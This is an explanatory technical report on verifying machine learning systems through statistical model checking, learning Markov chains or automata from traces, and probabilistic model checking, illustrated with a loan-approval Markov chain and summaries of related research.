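# Verifying machine learning systems by sampling their behaviour, learning a model and model checking it

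## What are sampling, model learning and model checking, and why combine them?

Formal verification uses mathematical argument to establish whether a system meets a stated requirement. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all use it (Wing, *Trustworthy AI*, 2020). Large machine learning systems often cannot be verified directly, so one family of methods combines three older techniques to verify them indirectly. Sampling runs the system many times and records what happens. Model learning condenses the records into a small automaton or Markov chain. Model checking then analyses this learned model exhaustively. Any proof is about the learned model, and it applies to the original system only to the extent that the two behave alike.

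Machine learning engineers use "model" to mean the trained network, while verification researchers use it to mean a simplified representation of a system. In this report, "model" has the second meaning, and "the system" is the trained network.

### Why a trained network is hard to verify

Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gives two main reasons why verifying a machine learning system differs from verifying a conventional program. First, a conventional program follows discrete logic that a person wrote, whereas training produces a network that works with probabilities and that nobody can easily read. Second, requirements such as robustness and fairness involve continuous quantities and statistics, whereas a classical requirement might simply be that a program never deadlocks.

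Wing's second reason is data. The classical task is to show M ⊨ P, "M satisfies property P". For a trained system, Wing rewrites this as D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data the system will receive. A recruiting tool should be fair to future applicants, but nobody wants a proof that covers every conceivable population, so somebody has to specify which populations count. That specification may be wrong.

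Tools such as Marabou and α-β-CROWN prove properties of feed-forward neural networks directly. But Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* that these tools cover a single forward pass, in which the network turns one input into one output. A system that writes text word by word or steers a vehicle acts over many steps, and its requirements usually concern the whole sequence.

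Direct verifiers also need the network's weights, but an outside auditor often has only a black box. This is a system that one can run and observe but not inspect, such as a credit-scoring service behind a web form. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) uses the term more narrowly, for a system known only through a fixed set of past executions. An auditor who receives a log file but cannot run the system is in that position.

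### A loan application as a Markov chain

Suppose a lender's automated system handles applications in steps. From the state "review", it approves an application with probability 0.5, rejects it with probability 0.3, and asks for more documents with probability 0.2, which returns the application to review. A trace is one recorded run, written as a sequence of states or observations. For example, the trace "review, review, approved" records an application that was approved after one request for more documents.

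This process is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC). A DTMC has a set of states, a starting state and, for each state, fixed probabilities of moving to each next state, which add up to 1. The loan chain has three states, two of which, "approved" and "rejected", are terminal. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) defines a terminal state as one where the chain stays with probability 1. A Markov chain has no memory beyond its current state, so an application that has come back four times has the same odds as a new one, which may not be true with real lenders.

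The quantity of interest is a reachability probability, the probability that a run ever enters a given set of states. Call the probability of ever reaching "approved" from "review" x. After one step the application has succeeded (probability 0.5), has failed (0.3), or is back in review (0.2), where its chance is x again because the chain has no memory. Hence

x = 0.5 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 + 0.2 · x

so 0.8x = 0.5 and x = 0.625. In a larger chain every state has its own unknown and its own equation of this kind. A model checker sets the unknown to 0 wherever the target is out of reach and solves the remaining equations together.

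For applicants from a second group, the same lender approves with probability 0.4, rejects with probability 0.4 and asks for documents with probability 0.2. The equation becomes y = 0.4 + 0.2y, which gives y = 0.5. The two groups' approval probabilities differ by 0.1 in a single review but by 0.125 over the whole process, because applicants who return to review face the same unequal odds again. Looking at a single review would therefore underestimate the gap that matters for a fairness requirement on final outcomes.

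If a loan officer can choose, at every review, between an ordinary check with the first group's odds and a strict check with the second group's, the result is a Markov decision process (MDP), a Markov chain in which an action chosen at each step affects the probabilities. The approval probability then depends on the officer's rule for choosing, called a scheduler. An officer who always picks the ordinary check approves 0.625 of applications in the long run, one who always picks the strict check approves 0.5, and every other rule gives a figure in between. Given an MDP, a model checker computes the highest and lowest probabilities over all schedulers.

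A finite automaton has states and transitions but no probabilities. It takes a sequence of symbols and either accepts or rejects it. Two states, "open" and "closed", are enough to express the rule that nothing may follow a decision. A document request leaves the automaton in "open", an approval or rejection moves it to "closed", and "closed" has no transition out. The automaton accepts "request, request, approve" and rejects "approve, request".

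### Three languages for properties

A model checker needs the requirement in a formal language, usually a temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs with operators such as X ("in the next step"), U ("until"), F ("eventually") and G ("always"). The formula `F approved` is true of the trace "review, review, approved" and false of "review, rejected".

Computation tree logic (CTL) concerns all the ways a run might continue from a given state. In the loan chain, EF approved is true at "review" because some continuation leads to approval. AF decided is false there because it requires every continuation to reach a decision of either kind, and a run could keep returning to review forever.

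Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "some" and "every" with probabilities. The formula P≥0.6 [F approved] means that approval eventually happens with probability at least 0.6. It holds for the first group, where the probability is 0.625, and fails for the second. Tools also accept the query P=? [F approved] and return the probability. The endless run that made AF decided false has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 and so on, which shrinks to zero, so P≥1 [F decided] is true. A machine learning system that draws its outputs at random can often produce a bad one with some minute probability, so an auditor learns little from knowing that a failure is possible and may learn much more from its probability.

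### What each technique needs and what it lacks

Sampling needs a system that someone can run and a property that a finite run can settle. It produces either an estimate of the probability that a run satisfies the property, or a yes-or-no answer with a bounded chance of error. Checking a temporal property from runs alone is called statistical model checking. *Simulation + Hypothesis Testing for Solving the Probabilistic Model Checking Problem* (Legay and Viswanathan, 2009) reduces this to finding out how biased a coin is, where each run is a flip that either satisfies the property or does not.

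The usual assurance is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which means that the error is at most epsilon with probability at least 1 − delta. With epsilon at 0.02 and delta at 0.05, a sampling procedure applied to the first group of applicants would give an estimate between 0.605 and 0.645 at least 95 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed does not depend on how many states the system has, which is the main attraction of sampling for very large systems. Independent runs are also easy to spread over many machines.

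However, every sampled run has to stop at some point. If an auditor cuts each loan trace after n steps, the expected share of approvals is 0.625 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ), which is 0.5 after one step, 0.6 after two and 0.624 after four. The cut-off matters little here, but it would matter if the lender asked for documents with probability 0.98, approved with probability 0.0125 and rejected with probability 0.0075. The probability of eventual approval would still be 0.625, but about 82 per cent of applications would have no decision after ten steps. No cut-off works for some requirements, such as the rule that every complaint eventually gets an answer, because a trace that ends with a complaint still pending neither satisfies nor violates that rule.

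The other gap Legay and Delahaye stress is nondeterminism. When the loan process includes an officer, its runs reflect whatever that officer happened to choose, so they don't directly show the worst choice available.

Model checking has neither limitation. The one-line equation for x covers infinitely many possible returns to review, and the MDP version covers every scheduler. A model checker takes a model and a formula and returns a verdict, a probability, or a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun et al., 2016) reports that, for probabilistic LTL, the complexity grows polynomially with the size of the chain but doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The model itself is hard to get. Engineers traditionally write it by hand from design documents, and no document states the transition probabilities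 of a trained network.

Model learning fills this gap. It builds an automaton or a Markov chain from traces or, in some versions, by running the system on inputs that the learning algorithm chooses. It can go wrong in two ways, both of which the loan example shows.

The first is ordinary sampling noise. Suppose an auditor records 81 complete applications from the first group, which pass through 100 review steps in total. Of these steps, 54 end in approval, 27 in rejection and 19 in a return for documents. The learned chain therefore has the probabilities 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19, and its approval probability is 0.54 / 0.81, or about 0.667, while the true value is 0.625. Counting approvals directly gives the same estimate, 54 / 81. When every recorded run is complete, a chain built from pooled counts reproduces the observed share of each outcome exactly, so for this question the model adds nothing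 to the samples.

The second kind of error comes from treating different situations as the same state. A model with this error can give the right probability for one outcome and a badly wrong one for another. Suppose the lender approves returning applications with probability only 0.1 and rejects the rest. Overall approval is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.52, and a learner that merges first and second reviews into a single state still gets this figure right. However large the sample, though, the merged model puts the probability that an applicant has to send documents and then gets the loan at about 0.087, more than four times the true value of 0.02.

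Wang and colleagues found an error like this in a leader election protocol. The true probability of success within a given number of rounds jumps as the number of rounds rises. The learned chain produced a smooth curve that did not match the true values, while plain sampling agreed with them. They also compared the methods on a set of benchmarks with known answers, giving each the same time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Sampling was significantly more accurate than learning, except on small systems, where learning also worked well.

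The case for combining the techniques therefore rests on questions that sampling handles badly, rather than on accuracy for a single simple question. These include questions about unbounded properties, long lists of queries, and questions about systems with choices in them. For long lists of queries, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deterministic Probabilistic Automata from a Model Checking Perspective*, found that learning saved considerable time once the time spent on it was spread over many properties, since each further property can be checked on the same model without new traces. For systems with choices, a learned MDP lets the model checker search over schedulers.

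Some systems cannot be restarted at will. Wang and colleagues could not feasibly collect thousands of independent runs from a water-treatment testbed, so they learned chains for three of its sensors from one long recording. On data from another day, the chains gave the observed readings an average probability of over 0.97 per step. This is good prediction, but the readings change slowly, which makes them easy to predict.

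### From black-box checking to neural networks

The idea of checking a system through a learned model goes back to *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999). The paper considers a customer who must run acceptance tests on, for example, a telephone switch without seeing its design. Model checking would verify only a design, while testing would exercise the switch itself but usually could not check a specific temporal property. The paper proposes a procedure that learns an automaton through experiments on the device, model checks the automaton, and tries any counterexample on the device.

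The guarantee depended on strong assumptions. The device had to be deterministic, the tester had to be able to reset it, and an upper bound n on its number of states had to be known. Even then, the worst case can take a huge number of steps. Peled and colleagues considered devices that, like a combination lock, respond differently only after one exact sequence of inputs, and in their case the response is a fault. With p possible inputs, ruling out such a fault takes on the order of pⁿ⁻¹ steps, or about a million for ten inputs and a bound of seven states. Without a bound, there is no guarantee. In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (2026), Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues call assumptions of this type typically unrealistic and argue that the method's main purpose should be to find bugs quickly.

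Statistical model checking arose separately, for systems with randomness. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) showed how to test a probabilistic temporal property from simulated runs while keeping the chance of each kind of wrong answer below a user-set limit. Its logic leaves out unbounded operators because a simulation needs a time limit.

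Researchers combined the two lines of work when they began to learn probabilistic models in order to check them. *Learning Continuous Time Markov Chains from Sample Executions* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) did this for chains whose transitions happen at random times rather than at fixed steps. *Learning Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2011) adapted the same family of algorithms to discrete-time chains and proved that, as the sample grows without limit, the learned chain assigns the right probability to every LTL property. The proof assumes that the system is itself a finite Markov chain in which the observations so far always determine the current state. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) extended the approach to systems that respond to inputs.

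All of this work dealt with systems such as protocols and embedded devices. It extended to neural networks at the end of 2017, when Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They treated a trained recurrent network, which processes sequences one element at a time, as the unknown device and learned a finite automaton from its outputs. Spieker and colleagues later applied model checking to language models. They build a Markov chain in which each state is the text generated so far, and check PCTL formulas on it with PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. They take the probabilities directly from the network's output instead of estimating them from samples. This removes sampling noise but requires access that many auditors lack.

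A trained network is harder to verify than a telephone switch or a three-state loan process, which raises several questions. How many runs does an auditor need, and what can those runs establish without a model? Which observations should count as one state, and how does an algorithm decide? When does a result for the learned chain also hold for the network, and with what error? Fairness adds another problem, because people must agree on a formula before a tool can check it. Another question is how well the methods have worked in practice on classifiers, systems already in use, networks that control machines, and language models and agents. In all these cases, as with the simple calculation of 54 approvals in 81 applications, we also need to ask what an auditor learns from the model that the samples had not already shown.

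## How much can sampling alone establish?

Statistical model checking is the baseline for judging any learned model. The auditor chooses a distribution of starting conditions, draws a condition from it at random for each run, and uses a small program called a monitor to decide whether the finished run satisfies the property.

### From a number of runs to an error bound

By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of n independent runs that pass differs from the true probability by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample size:

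n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Increasing precision by halving ε quadruples the number of runs, while increasing confidence by cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 only about doubles it, to 38,005.

An auditor can use the same runs to estimate the probabilities of many properties. If the auditor lists 1,000 properties in advance and allots each a thousandth of the allowed failure probability δ, estimating all of them to within 0.01 takes 52,984 runs, less than three times the number needed for one. This weakens the case for learning a model to handle long lists of properties, except for properties that no finite run can settle.

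Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so it is looser than necessary for yes-or-no outcomes. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial probabilities instead. For the earlier example of 81 loan applications with 54 approvals, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is the approval probability at which 54 or more approvals would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end is the probability at which 54 or fewer would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. This interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.77, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.52 to 0.82. Both contain the true value of 0.625.

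### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Often the auditor needs only a yes or a no, and a fixed sample is wasteful when the answer is obvious. Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, lets the auditor stop early. Suppose a regulator asks whether the lender approves at least 60 per cent of applicants. No realistic sample can separate 0.6 from 0.5999, so the auditor names an indifference region, say 0.55 to 0.65, inside which either answer will do. After m applications with d approvals, the auditor computes how much better the lower figure explains the data than the higher one:

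W = (0.55ᵈ · 0.45ᵐ⁻ᵈ) / (0.65ᵈ · 0.35ᵐ⁻ᵈ)

With a 5 per cent limit on each kind of error, the auditor answers "no" when W rises to 0.95/0.05 = 19, answers "yes" when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise takes another application. Taking logarithms turns these thresholds into parallel lines on a graph of approvals, d, against applications, m. The answer is "yes" once d is at least 0.60m + 7.04 and "no" once it is at most 0.60m − 7.04. If the first twelve applications are all rejected, the test ends with a "no", and if the first eighteen are all approved, it ends with a "yes". If the true rate is 0.65, the test takes about 130 applications on average, against roughly 260 for a plan with a fixed sample size and the same error limits.

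Because the two thresholds are approximations, the test does not strictly guarantee the error limits the user sets, as Legay and Viswanathan point out. In their example, with limits of 0.2 and 0.1, the guaranteed limits are only 0.222 and 0.125, but the error rates in simulation were 0.175 and 0.082. They also show that narrowing the indifference region from a width of 0.1 to 0.01 raised the number of runs from 55 to 627, while tightening both error limits from one in a hundred to one in ten billion raised it only from 335 to 1,467. When the true probability lies inside the indifference region, the test can take longer than a plan with a fixed number of runs.

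Their main case study, a circuit that converts analogue signals to digital ones, shows what sampling does well. They checked the circuit for saturation over 24,000 steps, where an earlier formal analysis had reached 31. They also tested conversion quality with a Fourier transform, which ordinary temporal logic cannot express. Sampling allows this test because the monitor can be any program that reads a finished run and returns yes or no.

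### Why repeated looks need a different interval

Wald designed the sequential test to be checked after every run. A Hoeffding or Clopper-Pearson interval is valid only at a sample size chosen beforehand, yet auditors commonly compute one, find it too wide, collect more data and compute another. This raises the chance that at least one interval misses the true value. If each interval has exactly a 5 per cent chance of missing, the chance that at least one of ten misses is about 19 per cent when they are computed at evenly spaced points as the sample grows.

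*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the usual kinds of confidence interval and for some true probabilities, anyone who keeps checking the interval as samples accumulate is certain to eventually see one that excludes the truth. The paper identifies six earlier papers on sampling MDPs whose correctness proofs overlook this. Kueffner and colleagues could not make the existing Hoeffding-based programs fail reliably in practice, because Hoeffding intervals are wide enough to compensate for the error.

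One fix is to divide δ among the looks, for example by giving the i-th look a share proportional to 1/i². A better option is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every run such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true value.

Some confidence sequences rest on a betting argument. For each candidate value q of the approval probability, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit and bets on each application at odds that are fair if q is correct. If q is correct, the gambler's expected fortune stays at one unit, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the fortune ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The auditor can therefore discard q once the fortune reaches 1/δ, which is 20 units for δ = 0.05, and the interval consists of the values not discarded.

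For 54 approvals in 81 applications, one confidence sequence gives an interval of about 0.49 to 0.81 for the approval rate. This is about 50% wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval, but it remains valid even if the auditor checks the results after every application and stops for any reason. The fairness checker VeriFair uses the same principle to sample adaptively.

### Systems in which somebody chooses

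To find the highest approval probability that any loan officer could produce, the auditor must be able to choose the actions. Kueffner and colleagues split δ among all state-action pairs and give each pair a confidence sequence. Every observed step tightens one of these sequences, which in turn tightens the upper and lower bounds on the highest approval probability. They also use the bounds to direct sampling towards the actions that currently look best. In their most efficient version, they bound the expected value of the next state without first bounding each transition probability.

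Researchers compared 20 variants on standard MDP benchmarks. The only earlier method they knew to be sound needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best variant on each benchmark, while the new value-based version needed 1.3 times as many.

This is sampling only in a loose sense, because the procedure stores each state it meets and counts the outcomes of each action there, in effect building a Markov model with error bars. The auditor must also see exactly which state the system is in. The benchmarks were hand-written MDPs with visible states, but a trained network has no such list of states. If the network makes all the choices, however, no choice is left open and ordinary sampling works again. Deep Statistical Model Checking starts from this case.

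### Neural controllers

*Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) applied sampling to three simulated machines with neural controllers: a car that has to climb out of a valley, a two-legged robot, and a magnet that floats above an electromagnet. The robot's controller had two layers of 400 neurons, which made it too large for Verisig, a tool that verifies neural controllers directly.

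They wrote the requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends temporal logic to continuous measurements and time windows. The formula ◇[0,10](x > 0.6), for example, means that the car's position x exceeds 0.6, the top of the hill, at some point in the first ten seconds. The robot had to cover a set distance within five seconds without falling, veering off or tilting by more than 45 degrees. The magnet's accumulated tracking error had to stay below a limit for five seconds.

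The procedure draws a batch of runs, checks whether the share that pass is above or below a threshold, and uses the Clopper-Pearson formula to compute the probability that this result is wrong. It stops when that probability falls below 1 or 5 per cent. The user doesn't have to specify an indifference region, but the number of runs grows without limit as the true probability of passing approaches the threshold. In practice, the average number of runs ranged from about 2 to 330, and the longest analysis took 55 seconds.

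The verdicts are harder to interpret than the resource use. The algorithm defines "true" to mean that the probability is below the threshold. Under this definition, the car's probability of reaching the top within ten seconds is between 0.6 and 0.9, but the paper's text implies that it is at least 0.9. It would also make the robot more likely to pass the 3.0 mark than the 2.4 mark, which is impossible, so at least one label in the robot's results must be wrong.

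Kueffner and colleagues' objection also applies to the stopping rule, because the rule recomputes a fixed-sample figure after every batch. Zarei and colleagues repeated each analysis 100 times and counted how often the verdict matched the majority verdict. The lowest agreement was 92 per cent, for a setting that was supposed to reach 95. Chance could explain a gap of that size, and agreement with the majority is a weaker test than agreement with a known answer.

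### Making each run go further

Simulations of road traffic are slow, and a developer may want results for many routes. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) describe a method that simulates pieces of road (a straight, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve) separately and combines the results. They have built it into VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems.

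A requirement such as "no more than one near-stop" depends on what happened earlier in the journey, so the method uses an automaton to record the relevant history from one piece to the next, such as whether a near-stop has already occurred. Cars also enter an intersection differently after a straight than they do when the intersection is simulated separately, so the method gives more weight to recorded runs whose starting conditions resemble how cars leave the previous piece.

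Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving policy on seven routes, with four requirements for each. In 15 minutes the method, which simulates pieces of routes, produced on average 14.6 times as many traces as simulating whole routes. Its estimates were closer to their long-run values, with a mean deviation of 0.029 against 0.039. When they divided a single 15-minute budget among the four pieces, the mean deviation was 0.038, almost the same as for whole routes. The advantage therefore comes from reusing the pieces on several routes.

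Each deviation is measured from the method's own result on a larger sample, so a constant bias would not show up. Across the 28 combinations, the two methods' larger-sample results differ by 0.039 on average and by at most 0.116, where whole-route simulation gave 0.310 and the combined estimate was 0.426. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the largest gap to a poor match between the conditions at the end of one piece and the start of the next. They give no error bound that would let a user detect such a mismatch.

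Peter Blohm's master's thesis at TU Wien, *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (2025), extends the reuse of runs to families of requirements. It starts from a template with blanks, such as "the pole never tilts by more than a and the cart never strays by more than b". Filling in the blanks gives infinitely many specifications, so an auditor cannot divide δ equally among them. Choosing a and b after seeing the data would also invalidate an ordinary test.

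Blohm's solution uses the ε-net, a set of runs that contains at least one violation of every specification in the family whose violation probability is ε or more. If a sample is an ε-net, any specification that it never violates must have a violation probability below ε. A random sample of size s is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) · (ln(1/δ) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − exp(−sε/8)))

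Here d is the family's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of runs that its specifications can divide into passes and failures in every possible way. The sample size s appears on both sides, so the auditor must solve for it numerically. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the auditor needs 3,919 runs for a family of dimension 1, compared with 459 runs without a violation for a single specification fixed in advance.

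For a network that balances a pole on a cart, the template above has dimension 2 and needs 6,824 runs, or about two minutes of simulation. A template with five blanks, which specifies how quickly the cart and pole must recover after a disturbance, needs 1,038,007 runs and about five hours. Blohm used the resulting specifications as alarms, and in 20 trials none went off during normal operation. When Blohm derived them from a tenth of the runs, the simple specification gave frequent false alarms but the complex ones still gave none, which suggests that a million runs is far more than the second template needs in practice. The guarantee covers only specifications that no sampled run violates, and Blohm's method does not estimate how often the others fail.

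### What runs cannot settle

**Rare failures.** If a system fails with probability p, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most 5 per cent when n is at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or about 3/p. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand at this level thus takes 2,995 runs without a failure, and one in a million takes about three million. If one run fails, the number of runs needed rises to about 4.7/p. Pomalapally and colleagues obtained 20 whole traces in 15 minutes on their slowest route, and at that speed three million would take more than four years.

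**Unbounded properties.** An auditor who has never seen a coin land heads cannot tell whether the probability of heads is zero or tiny. Yet if the coin is tossed forever, the probability of *eventually* seeing heads is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Kueffner and colleagues therefore assume that the auditor knows which transitions are possible, or at least knows a minimum probability for every transition that exists. With a known minimum, the auditor can sample a state until the lower bounds on the probabilities of its observed transitions add up to more than one minus that minimum. Any unseen transition would then have a probability below the minimum, which the assumption rules out. A network that draws its outputs at random may give thousands of options a minute probability, and then the minimum is too small to help.

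Every figure in this section depends on the distribution from which the auditor drew the starting conditions. Zarei and colleagues drew the car's initial position and speed from bell curves they chose, and different curves would give different probabilities. In separate work on image classifiers, Blohm approximated real inputs by adding slight noise to held-out images. The resulting robustness bounds agreed with fresh test images in 62 of 64 experiments, but those images came from the same collections. People who deliberately search for inputs that cause failures do not draw them from the auditor's distribution.

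Estimating that one group of applicants succeeds with probability 0.625 and another with 0.5 does not show where the gap arises. It could come from the first review, the treatment of returning applications, or a difference in how often each group has to send more documents. The auditor can find out by going back to the traces and counting what happened after each stage, then using those counts to estimate the transition probabilities of a Markov chain.

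## How is a model learned from observed behaviour?

Counting observed transitions gives a Markov chain only once the states are defined. The analyst can fix the states beforehand, leaving only the probabilities to estimate, or an algorithm can infer the states from recorded traces or from experiments it selects as it runs. The choice of states matters because a model checker can only check properties that depend on distinctions the states preserve, and because each extra state needs its own data.

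### When the states are fixed in advance

Suppose the traces leave state i Nᵢ times, and Nᵢⱼ of those times they go to state j. The frequency estimate of the probability of moving from i to j is Nᵢⱼ / Nᵢ. This formula gave the earlier estimate of 0.54 for the probability of approval, based on a sample of 100 loan reviews.

Suppose applicants may also withdraw, but nobody in the sample did. The frequency estimate for withdrawal is 0, so a model checker would report that withdrawal is impossible. The data do not support this, since if the true rate were 3 per cent, a sample of 100 reviews would contain no withdrawals about 5 per cent of the time.

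Laplace smoothing avoids the zero by adding one imaginary observation of every possible transition. The general form, which appears in *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018), adds β observations for each of k possible next states:

(Nᵢⱼ + β) / (Nᵢ + kβ)

With β = 1 and four possible outcomes, withdrawal has probability 1/104, or about 0.0096, and approval falls from 0.54 to 0.529. With β = 0.1, withdrawal would have probability of about 0.001. The analyst therefore chooses the probability of an unseen event rather than measuring it. In a rarely visited state, the choice of β can outweigh the data. If the traces visit a state twice and both visits lead to approval, β = 1 gives approval a probability of only 0.5 and each of the other three outcomes 0.167.

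Smoothing between every pair of states causes a worse problem. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) uses smoothing because it makes every transition probability positive, so the chain can get from any state to any other. In the loan chain, an approved application would then have a small probability of returning to review. Every application would eventually reach both "approved" and "rejected" with probability 1, so the difference between the two groups of applicants would disappear. An analyst should smooth only transitions that can actually occur.

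Estimating a transition probability to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 738 visits to the state where the transition starts, according to the Hoeffding bound. The total number of runs needed depends mostly on the states that runs rarely reach.

### Finding the states by merging

AAlergia, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2011, learns a model without being given a list of states. It first gives every distinct history its own state, then merges states whose histories seem to have the same future.

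AAlergia first arranges the traces in a prefix tree. Each node stands for one possible beginning of a trace and records how many traces begin that way. It then works outwards from the root, which is the first accepted state, and compares each neighbouring node with the accepted states in turn. If it finds a compatible state, it merges the node into that state. Otherwise the node becomes a new accepted state.

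Two nodes are compatible if they end in the same observation and their futures are similar enough. Wang and colleagues write the second condition as follows, for every possible continuation s:

|P₁(s) − P₂(s)| < √(6α · ln n₁ / n₁) + √(6α · ln n₂ / n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces that pass through the two nodes, and P₁(s) and P₂(s) are the shares of those traces that continue with s. A larger α allows more merging. AAlergia always takes these counts from the original tree, because samples pooled after passing a similarity test would no longer be independent.

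Mao and colleagues illustrate a merge in their 2016 paper with traces made of the observations A and B. All 22 traces begin with A, after which 15 continue with B and 7 with another A. Of the 15, 14 go on to an A, and from there 10 continue with B and 4 with A. The share continuing with B is 15/22 = 0.68 at the root and 10/14 = 0.71 at the later node. With α = 1, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.92 + 1.06 = 1.98, so the nodes pass. The algorithm redirects the edge that led to the later node back to the root, creating a loop, and adds the counts to get 25 for B and 11 for A. It then combines the branches below the two nodes in the same way. When no merges remain, it divides each count by the total for its state, which gives B a probability of 25/36, or 0.69. A final adjustment removes the probability that a recording stops, so that the chain describes runs of any length.

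The test is weak on small samples. Probabilities never differ by more than 1, so with a threshold of 1.98 at α = 1, the test would merge any two nodes of this size that end in the same observation. It can separate two nodes with equal counts only if each has at least 114 traces.

Suppose the lender that treats returning applications more harshly receives 1,000 applications, of which 500 succeed at once, 300 fail and 200 return. Of the 200 that return, 20 then succeed and 180 fail. The largest difference between the two reviews is in the share of applications rejected immediately, which is 0.3 in the first review and 0.9 in the second. At α = 1 the threshold is 0.602, just above this gap of 0.6, so AAlergia mistakenly merges the two reviews, as in the earlier example. At α = 0.5 the threshold falls to 0.426, and AAlergia keeps the reviews separate.

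The proof that AAlergia eventually finds the right structure requires α to be above 1, but on finite samples Mao and colleagues choose α with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

BIC = ln P(data) − ½ · |A| · ln N

P(data) is the probability that the learned chain gives to the traces, |A| is its number of states, and N is the total number of recorded observations. In the loan example, separating the two reviews raises the first term by 138, while the extra state adds only ½ · ln 2,200, or about 3.8, to the penalty. The smaller α therefore has a much better BIC score.

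Mao and colleagues use a golden section search to find the best α, repeatedly narrowing an interval around the highest score. This works reliably only if the score has a single peak. Wang and colleagues found that the BIC can fluctuate as the parameter changes, so they replaced the search with a genetic algorithm. It generates many candidate models, recombines the better ones and keeps the fittest.

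The observations recorded in the traces also limit what the learner can find. In their 2011 paper, Mao and colleagues recorded a ring of seven processes that each hold one bit. Neighbours with equal bits share a "token", and the ring is stable when one token remains. The traces contained either all seven bits or just the number of tokens. From 10,000 observations, the full traces produced a 182-state model in 50 seconds, while the token counts produced a 4-state model in half a second.

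The two models were about equally accurate on the time the ring takes to become stable. Their distances from the true distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.033 and 0.038. With only 320 observations, the distance was 0.540 for the model learned from full traces and 0.121 for the one learned from token counts. The token-count model is smaller and needs far less data, but it cannot be used to answer questions about a particular process.

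### Learning from one long run

AAlergia needs many independent runs from the same starting point, which some systems cannot provide. In *Learning Markov models for stationary system behaviors*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2012) learn from a single long recording instead. Each state in their model is a recent history, and the length of history can differ from state to state.

The algorithm starts with no memory at all and extends it only where a longer history improves prediction. Suppose that s is a sequence of recent observations and s′ is the same sequence without its oldest observation. The algorithm adds s to its tree of histories if

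P(s) · Σ P(x | s) · ln( P(x | s) / P(x | s′) ) ≥ ε

where the sum runs over every possible next observation x. The sum measures how much the older observation changes the prediction, and P(s) measures how often the situation arises. A history that is very informative but very rare therefore fails the test. As in AAlergia, the BIC sets the parameter, here ε.

Chen and colleagues tried this on a simulated telephone whose owner is less likely to answer after a long idle period. The true probability that a ringing phone was picked up was 0.512 overall, but 0.424 when the phone had been idle for at least two steps before ringing. From 2,560 observations, the algorithm learned a chain with a memory of one observation, which gave 0.447 in both cases. From 10,240 observations, it learned a chain with the correct 14 states, which gave 0.506 overall and 0.409 after the idle period.

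Some systems have no such finite memory. For a simulated die that depends on whether the number of heads so far is odd or even, the learned chain grew from 13 states to 21 as the recording grew from 360 observations to 20,000. Its results were still accurate, with a mean error of 0.0009 on 501 random formulas.

A chain of this type describes only a system's long-run behaviour. It can show how often a busy support system leaves a complaint waiting, but not how the system behaves just after installation, because the recording may have started at any point.

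### Learning by queries

The merging and suffix-tree methods depend on what the recordings contain. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) instead chooses which sequences to try. It learns a finite automaton using two types of query. A membership query checks whether the system accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query checks whether the current automaton matches the system on every sequence and, if not, returns a counterexample.

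L* stores the answers in a table. Each row is a sequence tried so far, each column is a possible continuation, and rows with identical entries count as the same state. For example, if the rule is that nothing may follow a loan decision, the empty sequence, "request" and "approve" are all acceptable. Every row is therefore identical at first, and L* proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "approve, request". L* then adds a column for the continuation "request", which separates the empty sequence from "approve" because a request may come first but may not follow an approval. The resulting automaton has three states, for an open application, a decided application and a broken rule. The earlier two-state version had no transition from "closed", so it didn't need the broken-rule state.

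L* finds the smallest correct automaton if its teacher answers both membership and equivalence queries correctly, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the automaton's size. Running a trained network on a sequence and reading the output answers a membership query, but this does not work for an equivalence query, which concerns infinitely many sequences. A recurrent network may not match any finite automaton, because it carries a vector of real numbers from step to step.

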